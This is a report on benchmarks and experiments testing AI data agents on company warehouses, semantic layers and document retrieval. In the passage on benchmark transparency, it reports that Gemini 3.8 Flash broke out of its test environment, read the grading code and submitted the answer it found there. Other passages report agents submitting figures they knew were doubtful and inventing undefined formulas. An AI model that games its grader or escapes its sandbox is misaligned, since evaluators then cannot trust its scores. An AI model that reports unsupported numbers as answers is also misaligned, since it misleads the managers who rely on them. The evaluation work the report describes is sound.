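No average moved by more than five points, but results on individual datasets changed greatly in both directions. Without hints, GPT-5.5 fell from 67% to 27% on a set of song sales in which the same song appears under several spellings, but rose from 66% to 91% on a set of business reviews. Hints can mislead because each one covers a whole dataset. In one case, an agent had the right answer but replaced it after reading a hint about damaged identifiers that applied to other questions.

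The averages are also small because the databases are small, so an agent can work out what they contain by looking. All three agents made more exploratory queries when they had no descriptions.

### A simulated delivery company

Argo-Bench, which Tomitsuka and colleagues at TextQL released in 2026, gives the agent a much larger warehouse and tests its decisions as well as the figures it reports. The researchers simulated a New York City restaurant delivery app with 81 million orders in 2024. They built the simulation from 34 public datasets and reports and tuned it to the city's published figures on real delivery apps. In 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons, the simulated costs and earnings per delivery came within 5% of the city's.

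The company's records are stored in the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, which large companies use for accounting and operations. The database has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and a single order creates records in dispatch, courier pay, restaurant payouts and the general ledger.

The agent sees only the company's records, but the researchers built the simulated company and know things the records don't show, such as which couriers steal food. In most of the 210 tasks, the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by banning accounts, moving a budget, publishing a table for a dashboard or filing a forecast. Software then compares what the agent submitted with the true state of the simulation and, for bans and budgets, calculates what the decision would have cost or saved.

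One task asks the agent to find couriers who split refunds with regular customers who falsely claim that their food never arrived. Each guilty courier costs the company about $140 in refunds. Deactivating an honest one costs about $384 in lost profit, and every decision costs $2 to review. Deactivating a courier therefore pays only if the agent is at least 74% sure of the courier's guilt. The score is

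100 × (1 − cost of the agent's decisions / cost of the cheaper simple policy),

with a minimum of zero, where the two simple policies are to ban nobody and to ban everybody. An agent that finds every guilty courier but also bans hundreds of honest ones can still score zero.

Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models available in September 2026, most of them newer than those in the Data Agent Benchmark. They counted a task as solved if the agent scored at least 95 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, solving 34.8% of the tasks and averaging 59.5 points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged between 49 and 52, and nine of the 14 averaged below 35. Opus scored 90.0 on finance tasks and 84.6 on dashboards, but only 35.3 on forecasts.

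Those figures are for each model at the highest reasoning effort tested, which lets it work longer before answering. At low effort, Opus averaged 32.6, so a company that uses a lower setting to save time or money is unlikely to match the published score. Each model tried each task only once per setting, so the results don't show whether it would give the same answer twice.

### Careful analysis of the wrong thing

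The researchers read the traces and found many failures in which the method was sound but the agent had used the wrong record, pursued the wrong objective or measured the wrong quantity. They ran the models at several effort settings, which gave 47 runs of each task discussed here.

In the membership dashboard task, the marketing team wanted to know whether discount offers had worked better than the same phone notification sent without a coupon. It wanted separate figures for customers with a paid membership and for everyone else, so the agent had to work out who was a member when each notification was sent.

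The warehouse has two records of membership, a contract with start and end dates and a history of billing events. When a member's card fails, the benefits continue for seven days, but the company doesn't cancel the contract until about three weeks after the failed payment. For about two weeks, the contract table still lists someone who has lost the benefits as a member.

Of the 47 runs, 24 relied on the contract dates. Twelve of these allowed for cancellations but still counted 7,664 too many messages as sent to members, when the true total was 861,125. The other 12 ignored cancellations and counted 36,824 too many. Even the smaller error, under 1% of the total, was enough to reverse one of the 31 comparisons for members, making an offer appear better than the plain notification when it was worse, or worse when it was better.

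Only three runs produced the right table. They used the billing history and then checked it against a third record, the orders on which the company had applied a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, as the failing runs had, but started again after finding 1,057 orders on a single day from supposed members who had received no benefit. Its next rule ended membership as soon as a card failed, which conflicted with 903 orders. After it added the seven days, only seven mismatches remained.

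At a lower effort setting, Opus wrongly counted former members as members. It checked its work by confirming that 99.9% of the orders with a benefit came from customers it had counted as members. This would have revealed any members it had missed, but not the former members it had included.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to choose where to cut $9.6 million from the $24.0 million that the company spent on courier bonuses in a year. Astra found places and hours in which the company had withheld bonuses at random, estimated how many hours of courier work the bonuses had bought, and cut them where they had bought the fewest. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid surge pay, the extra it pays when couriers are scarce. Astra's plan lost $86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same percentage, with no analysis, would have saved $402,037.

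Opus got the same request and worked out that bonuses were a substitute for surge pay. It cut bonuses where each dollar prevented the least surge pay, and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Both plans cut the required amount, so a reviewer who checked only the size of the cut would have approved both.

When the researchers expanded the request to explain what the bonuses were for and mention the random test, the average score over the 47 runs rose from 18.5 to 61.7, and Astra's rose from 0 to 74.9. The dollar amounts depend on TextQL's assumptions about how couriers respond to pay, so they can be used to compare plans for the simulated company but not to estimate how much a real one would save.

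**The location check-ins.** In the third example, the agent only had to count the location messages the courier app sent each month. While a courier waits for work, the app sends a message every half hour, but the warehouse keeps only the hourly ones. In 46 of the 47 runs, the agent got all 12 months wrong, although the grader accepted any answer within 1%.

In 29 runs the agent gave the same message count for January, 13,575,751. The true count was 14,541,453, about 7% higher. A manager who checked the answer by asking another model could easily have received the same wrong number and taken it as confirmation. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap in the records and wrote that it couldn't tell from its count how many messages the app had sent, but submitted the number anyway. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest setting, added the missing messages back.

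A vague request could also lead runs to agree on a wrong answer. When the researchers asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full, 27 runs gave 12,580 for January and the other 20 gave 1,531. The answer key had 5,811 because it counted only orders that the platform itself had refused, not those that restaurants had rejected. No run passed until the request explained this, and then 18 did. Tomitsuka and colleagues accept that the wording was partly to blame, but managers often word questions just as loosely.

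Format checks would have missed most of these errors. Agents published 1,750 dashboard tables that had the required columns and data types, and 66.9% of them contained at least one wrong value or row.

Statistical checks can also fail. One task asked which of 308 suspicious couriers were stealing orders. GPT-6 Astra trained models on earlier cases, labeling couriers as thieves if the company had deactivated them or confirmed a theft, and the rest as honest. The models scored 0.932 at separating the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 254 of the 456 earlier suspects whom the company's fraud software had never deactivated were thieves. Astra acted on one courier, who was not among the 78 thieves it was meant to find.

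The request had encouraged this approach by suggesting that the company's past decisions showed how to recognize a thief. Given a shorter request without that suggestion, the same model at the same setting caught 40 of the 78 and banned no honest couriers. The score of 0.932 measured agreement with flawed labels, much as a leaderboard score can measure agreement with a flawed answer key.

### Forecast ranges that were too narrow

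In 72 of the Argo-Bench tasks, the agent had to forecast a figure such as next month's courier pay. It gave a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true value with 80% probability. Across 4,553 forecasts, the ranges contained the true value only 44.8% of the time.

The scoring gave the agents no reason to make their ranges so narrow. The penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Apart from the effect of a limit on the worst scores, an agent therefore does best on average by reporting the range it estimates has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

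Some of the misses were hard to avoid, because the agents had at most one year of data and couldn't know how much orders rise in December. Outside December, the agents were more overconfident than a simple rule that repeats the latest month's figure and sets its range from the size of past monthly changes. Their ranges contained the true value 44.7% of the time, compared with 66% (21 of 32 forecasts) for the rule. In December the agents did better than the rule, at 43.2% compared with 34% (15 of 44). All the forecasts concern the same simulated year, so an unusual month would affect many of them at once.

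The forecasting tasks also make the overall averages harder to interpret, because each score depends on the baseline TextQL chose. The same forecasts of June courier pay, with a typical error of only 1.57%, would average 84.7 points against one baseline and 6.0 against a stricter one.

### What the two benchmarks leave out

TextQL's warehouse has no outdated tables that contradict the current ones. Three consultants who install such systems for companies helped design it, and they named this as the biggest difference from their customers' warehouses. Tomitsuka and colleagues left out the contradictions deliberately, because otherwise the right answer would depend on unwritten conventions.

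That makes the grading more reliable, but it removes a type of error that Anthropic blames for many of its own agent's wrong answers. The Data Agent Benchmark includes some duplicate and conflicting records, but most of its databases are too small to contain forty plausible revenue tables. Neither benchmark can measure how often an agent would choose the wrong table from so many.

The Data Agent Benchmark also gives an agent that says it can't find a reliable answer the same zero as one that confidently reports a wrong figure. GPT-5.5's 57% score therefore doesn't mean that it confidently gave wrong answers the other 43% of the time. The 57% is also somewhat generous, since the scoring ignores wrong statements that accompany a right answer.

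The companies behind the two benchmarks, Hasura PromptQL and TextQL, sell data agents. When PromptQL announced the Data Agent Benchmark in June 2025, its press release invited readers to book a demonstration. Low scores for general-purpose agents help these companies argue that customers need a specialised product, but neither paper reports a score for its company's product.

Outsiders can check the Data Agent Benchmark more easily than TextQL's benchmark, because the questions, scoring programs and agents' runs are public. TextQL published its questions and a copy of the warehouse but keeps the simulator and graders private, and it scores official entries on a second simulated world. This prevents developers from memorising the answers, but others have to trust TextQL's grading. TextQL does report problems it found itself, including an early round in which Gemini 3.8 Flash got out of its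 test environment, found the grading code and submitted the answer it read there. TextQL discarded that round and isolated later runs from the grader.

Neither benchmark asks open "why" questions, but *DAComp* (2026) includes open-ended business problems, in which the agent has to plan an investigation, interpret the findings and make recommendations. The test used older models, which averaged below 40% on these tasks. An AI judge awarded the scores, so their accuracy depends on how well the judge can tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one.

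## Experiments that give the agent agreed metric definitions

Many agents in Argo-Bench calculated carefully but measured the wrong quantity, because the request left them to work out what to measure. A company can settle some of these questions in advance by writing a definition of each metric and having the agent use it. Companies that sell data tools have run most of the experiments on this approach.

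### How a semantic layer produces a number

With a semantic layer, the model only has to match the question to a list of agreed terms, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a better-defined task than writing SQL. Someone at the company has to write the list first. For the company with two orders and a $50 refund, it might include these entries:

| Entry | Kind | Definition |
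|---|---|---|
| `gross_revenue` | Metric | Sum of `amount` in the orders table |
| `refunds` | Metric | Sum of `amount` in the refunds table |
| `net_revenue` | Metric | `gross_revenue` minus `refunds` |
| `fiscal_quarter` | Dimension | Fiscal quarter in which the customer placed the order |
| `store_region` | Dimension | Region of the store that took the order |

A dimension is a property the software can use to group or filter a metric. When a manager asks for last quarter's net revenue, the model reads the list and requests the metric `net_revenue` with a filter on `fiscal_quarter`. The software looks up the formula, writes the SQL and returns $250. A well-built layer totals the orders and refunds separately before subtracting, so it can't count an order twice. In text-to-SQL, the model has to get the formula and joins right and handle empty refund cells correctly each time somebody asks.

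Besides picking gross revenue when the manager meant net, the model can group sales by `store_region` when the manager meant the customer's region, filter on the wrong quarter, or forget a filter. The software runs all of these requests without an error because each one is valid. But if the agent keeps the name "gross revenue" in its reply, a manager who can't read SQL will understand which figure it is.

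Some companies put the same definitions in a document that the model reads before writing its own SQL. People also call this a semantic layer, although nothing forces the model to follow it. Below, "semantic layer" means the software and "written guide" means the document.

### The dbt Labs test

dbt Labs makes a popular tool for preparing warehouse tables and sells a semantic layer. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), compared the layer with text-to-SQL on 11 questions about a fictional insurer called ACME. The layer's definitions settle points that the tables leave open. In a worked example from SLayer, a tool that can import these definitions, "total loss" is the sum of loss payments and loss reserves, so a query that added up only the payments would return too low a total.

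Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex answered every question 20 times with each method. On the original tables, three of the questions needed longer chains of joins than the layer's software supports.

| | Text-to-SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | Text-to-SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions the layer covered | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% with both models |
| 3 questions it did not cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% with both models |
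| All 11 questions | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% with both models |
| All 11, after three tables were added | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% (Sonnet), 100% (Codex) |

The layer led by eight points overall on the original tables because it did far better on the questions it covered. It was useless on the rest, all of which Codex answered correctly with plain SQL.

Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to add as few tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. It added three, each combining some of the original tables. Text-to-SQL improved by 25.5 points with Sonnet and 19.6 with Codex. These gains were larger than the layer's remaining leads of 8.2 and 15.9 points. A company whose agent writes its own SQL may therefore gain a lot just by adding a few such tables.

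The final scores are probably higher than a company would see, because the model that designed the new tables knew the test questions. The text-to-SQL prompt also included the structure of the whole database, which Ganz and Perigaud admit isn't practical for larger databases.

Running each question 20 times shows whether the answers are consistent, but the sample is only 11 questions. A system that can answer 76% of questions like these would have about a 5% chance of getting all 11 right (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), so a system with a perfect score could still have a much lower success rate on other such questions.

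### The claim that the layer never fails silently

Ganz and Perigaud's tables don't establish their claim that the layer reports when it can't answer a question and "never silently returns wrong data". In a preliminary comparison of models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 87.2% or 87.5% on the eight covered questions at each of the four effort settings.

According to dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort*, each model answered each of the eight questions five times, so a full set is 40 runs. A score of 87.5% is 35 correct runs out of 40, and 87.2% fits 34 out of 39, with one run missing. Opus thus failed five runs at every setting, the same number it would fail by getting one question wrong on all five tries.

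Ganz and Perigaud don't explain these failures, and an accuracy score counts both an error message and a wrong number as failures. If Opus kept submitting a request that the software rejected, their claim holds. If it kept choosing the wrong metric or filter, the layer returned wrong data without warning about 20 times. The failures follow a regular pattern, so explanations such as random glitches are unlikely, but the scoring program might also have rejected a correct answer because of its layout.

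Among the other models, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off failed two of its 40 runs, and Sonnet failed four of 220 after the tables were added. Elsewhere in the article, Ganz and Perigaud make a more careful promise, that the query will be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions, which the software can't guarantee.

### A short written guide

Cube also sells a semantic layer, but its experiment, reported in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026), tested a written guide. Three models were each asked 100 questions about a sample retail database twice, once with only the table structure and once with a guide of about 9,000 characters added. For each answer, the model wrote a single query without seeing any data or retrying. The results cover 99 questions because one question's reference query was too heavy to run.

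| | Table structure only | With the guide | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The guide gave the models facts that the table structure doesn't contain. For example, the inventory table records the stock on hand every day, so adding up the days counts the same goods repeatedly. Without the guide, models often did this and reported roughly a thousand times the true stock. Another such fact is that the data ends in 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that starts from today's date returns nothing.

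Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong with the guide. Many of the missed questions needed percentiles, correlations or long chains of steps that the guide didn't define. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect that adding more definitions would fix these errors, but they didn't test this.

The analyst who wrote the guide knew the database and had not seen the questions "in their final form", so an earlier draft could have influenced the guide. A Claude model judged the answers in both conditions, so any favouritism towards Claude should largely cancel out of the gains.

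Hints had little effect on average scores in the Data Agent Benchmark, but its agents could explore small databases before answering. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment, without giving figures, in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than the models without a guide. That result is a reason not to expect the same 17 to 23 points from a working agent.

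### Definitions worked out from the data

Bodo, another data-tool company, reported a perfect score on dbt's 11 questions without any hand-built models. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system that first studies the database. It counts empty cells and distinct values in every column, has a language model describe each column, and stores the descriptions and the links between tables in a graph.

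To answer a question, a model writes a short program in PyDough, Bodo's query language, and software translates the program into SQL. The model never writes a join, because the graph contains the links between tables. Four of the 11 questions depend on a link that normally runs through a table missing from the ACME database, so the system had to infer that link from column names and data.

It answered correctly in all 220 runs on the original tables. Muller-Molina compares this with 64.5% for text-to-SQL and gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, but dbt Labs also reported 100% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

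The comparison changes several things at once, so we can't tell from the score how much the graph contributed. Bodo used a DeepSeek model and made about 11 model calls per question. It used five drafts to identify the relevant columns, made three attempts to answer the question, and used another call to choose between the answers if they disagreed. A single text-to-SQL call has none of these safeguards. Bodo also ran the queries on a local copy of the database, because dbt's set-up requires an account.

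Muller-Molina says joins are most of what makes ACME difficult, and software can often recover joins by studying the data. Software can't work out in the same way whether the finance team subtracts refunds from revenue, because that is a decision and revenue can be calculated either way. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports that when Anthropic had a model generate metric definitions from raw tables and query logs, the definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities they were supposed to remove.

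### Tests from outside the three companies

When dbt Labs first ran its 11 questions in 2023, it invited others to replicate the test and try the full question set. Yi Ai's *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) did something close to that with a different layer. It scored 38 of the 44 questions in the ACME set, running each three times with GPT-5.6 Luna.

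In Ai's system, the model chooses from options that software finds for each question. It can't write SQL. This matters in an insurance database, where the same table links people to policies as holders, selling agents or underwriters. Each role is a separate option, and the software adds the matching filter.

| | Text-to-SQL | Ai's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
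| Questions right at least once | 31 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Runs that returned a wrong result | 29 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs that returned no answer | 0 of 114 | 1 of 114 |

An AI judge flagged seven more text-to-SQL runs as right only by luck, because their queries would probably give a different result on other data. Unlike dbt Labs, Ai counted refusals separately from wrong answers, so Ai's results are better evidence that a layer can refuse a question instead of answering it wrongly.

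However, this isn't a neutral replication, because Ai built the system while looking at the benchmark's questions and gave it definitions that the text-to-SQL model didn't get. After seeing the results, Ai also chose which six questions to exclude. With all 44 questions included, the layer answered 38 correctly every time and text-to-SQL did so for 22, so the exclusions don't explain the gap.

Qing Ye, an independent researcher, tried to separate the effect of the definitions from that of the tools that deliver them in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026). Ye used DABStep, a benchmark about payment fees created by the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face. Its tables are simple, but the fee rules are in a manual. In one set-up, the agent could look up definitions one at a time. In another, it had the same lookup tools, but Ye had blanked out the definitions.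 The scores below are for the hard questions.

| What the agent received | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 14% | 23% | 23% | 37% |
| Lookup tools, definitions blanked out | 19% | 23% | 38% | 51% |
| Whole manual pasted into the prompt | 23% | 43% | 24% | 50% |
| Lookup tools with definitions | 55% | 57% | 68% | 77% |

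The definitions accounted for most of the gain with every model. How the agent received them also mattered, because the pasted manual contained the same rules and worked much less well. For instance, an empty cell in the fee table means that a rule applies to every kind of transaction. When agents with the pasted manual were asked for an average fee on a credit transaction, they dropped the rows with empty cells and got 0.353053 instead of the correct 0.352294. The manual explained this convention, but only in one passage of a prompt of about 24,000 characters.

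Ye scored most runs with an answer key reconstructed from other teams' submissions, which inflated scores by a few points. On the benchmark's official grader, GLM still scored much higher with the lookup tools (52%) than with the pasted manual (19%). Part of the gain may come from details Ye clarified when turning the manual into definitions.

The definitions improved accuracy only on questions about the subject they described. On 38 hard questions that weren't about fees, GPT-5.6 got 11 right with the definitions, 10 with the pasted manual and 14 with the table structure alone.

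### Definitions the agent can ignore

Omni, which sells analytics software, tested its own product against a leading coding agent on 100 questions its staff had asked. Omni's product has to build every query through the semantic layer, and it answered 95 questions correctly. The coding agent had the same layer as reference material, with instructions for using it, but was free to ignore the definitions. It answered 74 correctly.

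In one case the coding agent found the right definitions and read a warning not to join campaigns to sales through the membership table. It then used that join in its query and reported a campaign worth $55.5 billion in potential sales.

Omni improved its definitions during the test, which raised its lead from about eight points to 21. The 21-point lead therefore reflects performance on questions the product's makers had studied. The eight-point lead is a safer guide to the value of requiring the agent to use the layer, although some of it may come from a second agent in the product that checks answers.

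In *GROUND* (2026), Pillai, an engineer at Cox Automotive, tested AI models on 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety data. A model given only the table structure got 65% right, and one given approved definitions got 68%. Pillai's full system, which also received the approved joins and the user's access rules, got all 40 right. In that system, code checked each query and sent it back if it broke a rule.

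The definitions stopped the model from leaving out required filters, but a third of its queries still included data the user wasn't allowed to see. A regional manager can get a wrong figure even with a correct definition if the query covers the whole country.

Pillai's system still relied on the agent's judgement. In a harder test, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked for "year-over-year change", which the approved list didn't define. It should have declined, but it invented a formula in all three runs.

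### Coverage or visible failure

Text-to-SQL can attempt any question the tables might answer, but a semantic layer can answer only questions covered by the definitions its maintainers have written. When Ye turned the DABStep definitions into ready-made calculations, they gave the right answer on all 176 hard questions they covered and no answer on the other 156. Ai, who built a semantic layer, still thinks text-to-SQL with some written context may be the better choice for simple questions and databases that few people use, because a layer's definitions and software take work to maintain.

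Models are also getting better at writing SQL. On dbt's original tables, text-to-SQL accuracy rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 64.5% in 2026. On the 176 DABStep questions that the ready-made calculations covered, agents working from written definitions scored 61% with the weakest model and 95% with GPT-5.6. The advantage of using the ready-made calculations was therefore 39 points with the weakest model but only five with GPT-5.6. On questions that required more reasoning on top of the fee rules, however, GPT-5.6 scored 56% and Sonnet 5 scored 60%.

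One argument for fixed definitions is that they make answers more repeatable. In Ai's test, text-to-SQL answered ten of the 38 questions correctly in some runs but not in others. Omni's product gave the same answer in two runs on 96 of 100 questions, while the closest alternatives changed 30 answers. If two departments bring different revenue figures to a meeting, someone has to check them, even if one is right.

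The other advantage is that a missing definition can produce an error message, which sends the manager to an analyst. For a rough estimate, a manager might prefer a figure that is probably right to waiting for the analyst. But in a board report or an audit, a wrong number can do far more harm than the delay.

Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer where accuracy is critical and falling back on text-to-SQL for exploratory questions it doesn't cover. On their original tables, this combination would have scored 100% with Codex and about 92% with Sonnet ((8 × 100% + 3 × 70%) / 11), assuming the agent always knows which questions the layer covers. The fallback also reintroduces silent errors, since Sonnet got 30% of the text-to-SQL answers wrong. To keep failures visible, the agent would have to mark which figures came from an agreed definition and which came from a query it wrote itself.

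### Problems that remain with good definitions

Someone has to decide what each metric means. In its summary of the retail test, Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* concedes that a better model won't produce correct answers if a team hasn't agreed what revenue means. A mistaken definition is also harder to notice in a layer than in one analyst's query. If the finance team starts subtracting refunds in the quarter it pays them, and nobody updates a layer that subtracts them by order date, every manager will get the same outdated figure, so comparing figures won't reveal the error. Companies can catch this by testing the layer against golden queries, if they update those too.

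Another weakness of written guides is that their effect depends on the model. MotherDuck, a data warehouse company, refined its guide for DABStep until a cheap Google model correctly answered all 445 questions the company counted. MotherDuck warns that the last few points came from wording tuned to that model, so another model or an update might respond differently to the same text. Two departments using different models could get different figures from the same guide.

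Definitions don't help with late data either. If recent orders are missing from the data warehouse, everyone who asks that morning gets the same low figure, even if they ask again.

Open questions about causes are even harder, because the answer isn't a metric. Kolli and colleagues have reviewers check for unsupported causal claims separately from the choice of tables and the SQL. Agreed definitions can help the agent show that most of a fall in net revenue came from one region. But to find out whether a competitor's discount caused the fall, it would need evidence about the competitor's prices and the customers who left, which a list of the company's metrics is unlikely to contain.

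## Experiments with outdated, conflicting and missing sources

The reason a figure changed is often in the company's documents, such as incident reports, policy pages or chat threads about a broken data feed, and many data agents search these as well as the data warehouse. But some documents contain rules the company has dropped, some contradict each other, and some questions aren't answered in any of them.

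An example from OpenAI shows how useful the documents can be. An employee asked why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other applications, had dipped in December 2025. In a reply reproduced by Xu and colleagues, the agent said that a logging fault had begun on 13 November and undercounted usage after the launch of ChatGPT 5.1. The old usage records went empty until a newer logged event became the source of truth. The counts alone could not have explained the dip, because a usage table shows the same fall whether people use a feature less or the system records it less. The agent could also search OpenAI's Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, which cover launches and reliability incidents.

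The same search could have misled the agent if it had found only a page written before 13 November. That page would probably have listed the old records as the right ones, and the agent could have counted from an empty source.

### How an agent finds a passage

Most systems find documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to the model with the question. The software first splits each document into passages of, typically, a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these in an index. When a manager asks a question, it converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest passages, often ten of them. The usual measure of closeness between a question A and a passage B is

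cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|),

where A · B multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

The formula doesn't account for a document's date, its author or whether a newer document has replaced it. Suppose a company's 2024 policy allowed returns within 60 days and its 2026 policy allowed them within 30 days. The two sentences are almost identical, so they score almost the same for the question "How long do customers have to return an item?", and the old one may score slightly higher. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes construction contracts in which documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 amend one another on the grade of concrete for a station. A similarity search returns passages from all three, but only the chain of amendments shows which grade applies.

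A passage can closely match a question without being complete or authoritative. Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from an exception on the next page. Informal messages greatly outnumber official pages in most companies, so passing remarks have many more chances to match a question. The simulated company that Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, for example, has about 275,000 Slack documents and 5,000 official wiki pages.

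Most of Sun's team work at Onyx, an AI software company, and the team compared the simulated documents with some of Onyx's own. In both collections, the average similarity between a document and the ten documents most similar to it was 0.83, against 0.69 for a collection of web pages, so company documents are harder to tell apart. On 500 questions about the simulated company, GPT-5.4 answered 51.4% correctly with similarity search and 68.8% with ordinary keyword search. The similarity search found only 46% of the documents needed.

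### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested what happens when a search returns an outdated document. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each case, the researchers prepared two documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer.

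A failure counted only if the model had answered correctly without any document and then answered incorrectly after reading the outdated one. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly. A single outdated document led it to change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

The prompt in the main tests told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, so part of the effect comes from that instruction. When the researchers removed it and gave two smaller open models the document alone, the document overturned 37% of Qwen's correct answers and 30% of Llama's, compared with 75% and 66% with the instruction. Many companies tell their agents to rely on company documents, since a model can't learn the company's rules from its training. The test is therefore easier than business use in one respect, because these models could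 already answer correctly without the document, whereas a model that reads an old refund policy has no information about the new one.

The models followed the up-to-date versions in 97% to 100% of trials, so they weren't simply bad at using documents. This result suggests that they relied on old and new documents about equally.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it had only correct sources, and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated ones. The percentages fit a set of 144 questions, so the difference is nine questions. In this test the model also had the correct source, while in the Danish test it had only the outdated one. An old document probably causes the most errors when the search misses the current one, which will often happen in a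 company with many near-identical documents.

### Sources that contradict each other

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) separates two kinds of contradiction in company records. In the first, two sources disagree about the same fact, as when a slide and an email give different budgets. In the second, one record has several revisions, and the newest is correct for a question about today but an older one is correct for a question about last March.

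There is little evidence on how models handle contradictory sources. Sun and colleagues created pairs of near-identical documents with certain facts changed, and wrote 20 questions about them. GPT-5.4 got 90% right with keyword search, 80% when it explored the files itself and 60% with similarity search. The methods that found more of the necessary documents scored higher (they found 82.5%, 72.5% and 55%, respectively), so many of the errors may have come from the search and not from choosing wrongly between two conflicting pages. With only 20 questions, each answer changes a score by five percentage points.

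When sources contradict each other, people can also miss errors if they only compare an answer with the source it cites, as they often do. An agent that reports a 60-day return period and links to the outdated 2024 policy has quoted its source correctly. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), which pairs current and superseded versions of 80 company policies, therefore does not give an answer credit merely because an outdated document supports it.

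### Databases that change after the agent has learned them

Agents also keep notes about the warehouse, such as which tables hold sales data. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose notes list three sales tables when the company has since added more. New queries may then return incorrect results, such as a sales total that is too low, without causing an error. If the company had instead renamed a listed table, the query would have failed and somebody would have looked into it.

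*EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) altered BIRD's databases in ten ways, such as renaming columns and splitting one table into several, but kept the questions the same. Changes to tables hurt accuracy much more than changes to columns, probably because splitting a table forces the model to write joins it didn't need before. The models were older, up to GPT-4, and each received a description of the new structure. The test therefore measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar design, not whether an agent discovers that its notes are out of date.

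*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) tests that second problem by changing tables without telling the agent and comparing the results with those from matched tasks in which nothing changed. An earlier benchmark told agents about each change, which removed the hardest step, noticing it. In a company, an engineer may alter a table without anyone updating the agent's notes. Similarity search will keep returning the old note, because it still matches the question as closely as before.

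### When part of the evidence is missing

An agent may also search only one of the places that hold relevant data. One *DAComp* task required selecting job records by education level. One column gave the education requirement in a fixed format, but for some jobs it appeared only in the free-text job description. The agent filtered on the fixed-format column and never searched the descriptions, so it skipped the required steps of extracting further records from the text and then applying more detailed rules to them. *DAComp* counts these as two missing data sources, although both concern the same column.

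The agent analysed 9,073 of the 11,838 records it needed, leaving out 2,765, or 23%. A count of all the jobs would therefore be 23% too low. An average might be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on how the missing jobs differed from the rest. Even if the later calculations were correct, the results would describe the wrong set of jobs. *DAComp* classes this as a planning failure. Such failures made up about a fifth of all failures in its analysis tasks, while calculation and execution errors made up 59%.

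Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 20 questions whose answers were not in the half-million documents. The model recognised that the answer was missing every time, with all three search methods. This is a good result, though from a small sample.

Models do much worse with databases. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a flaw into each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD. Some questions became ambiguous or contradictory, some asked for facts outside the database, and others needed a table or column that was missing. One asks about "the person with id 5" in a database with no table of people. A model may assume, without saying so, that "person" means "actor" and write a query that runs without an error.

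The researchers gave 16 models the flawed questions and the originals under three instructions. The averages were:

| Instruction to the model | Flaws the model recognised | Abstention on flawed questions (0 = never, 1 = always) | Original questions for which it wrote SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 31.9% | 0.177 | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 0.635 | 90.3% |
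| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 0.936 | 52.3% |

Without a warning, models usually wrote a query anyway. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only 49.2% of the flaws. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% of them the model had added an assumption that neither the question nor the database supported.

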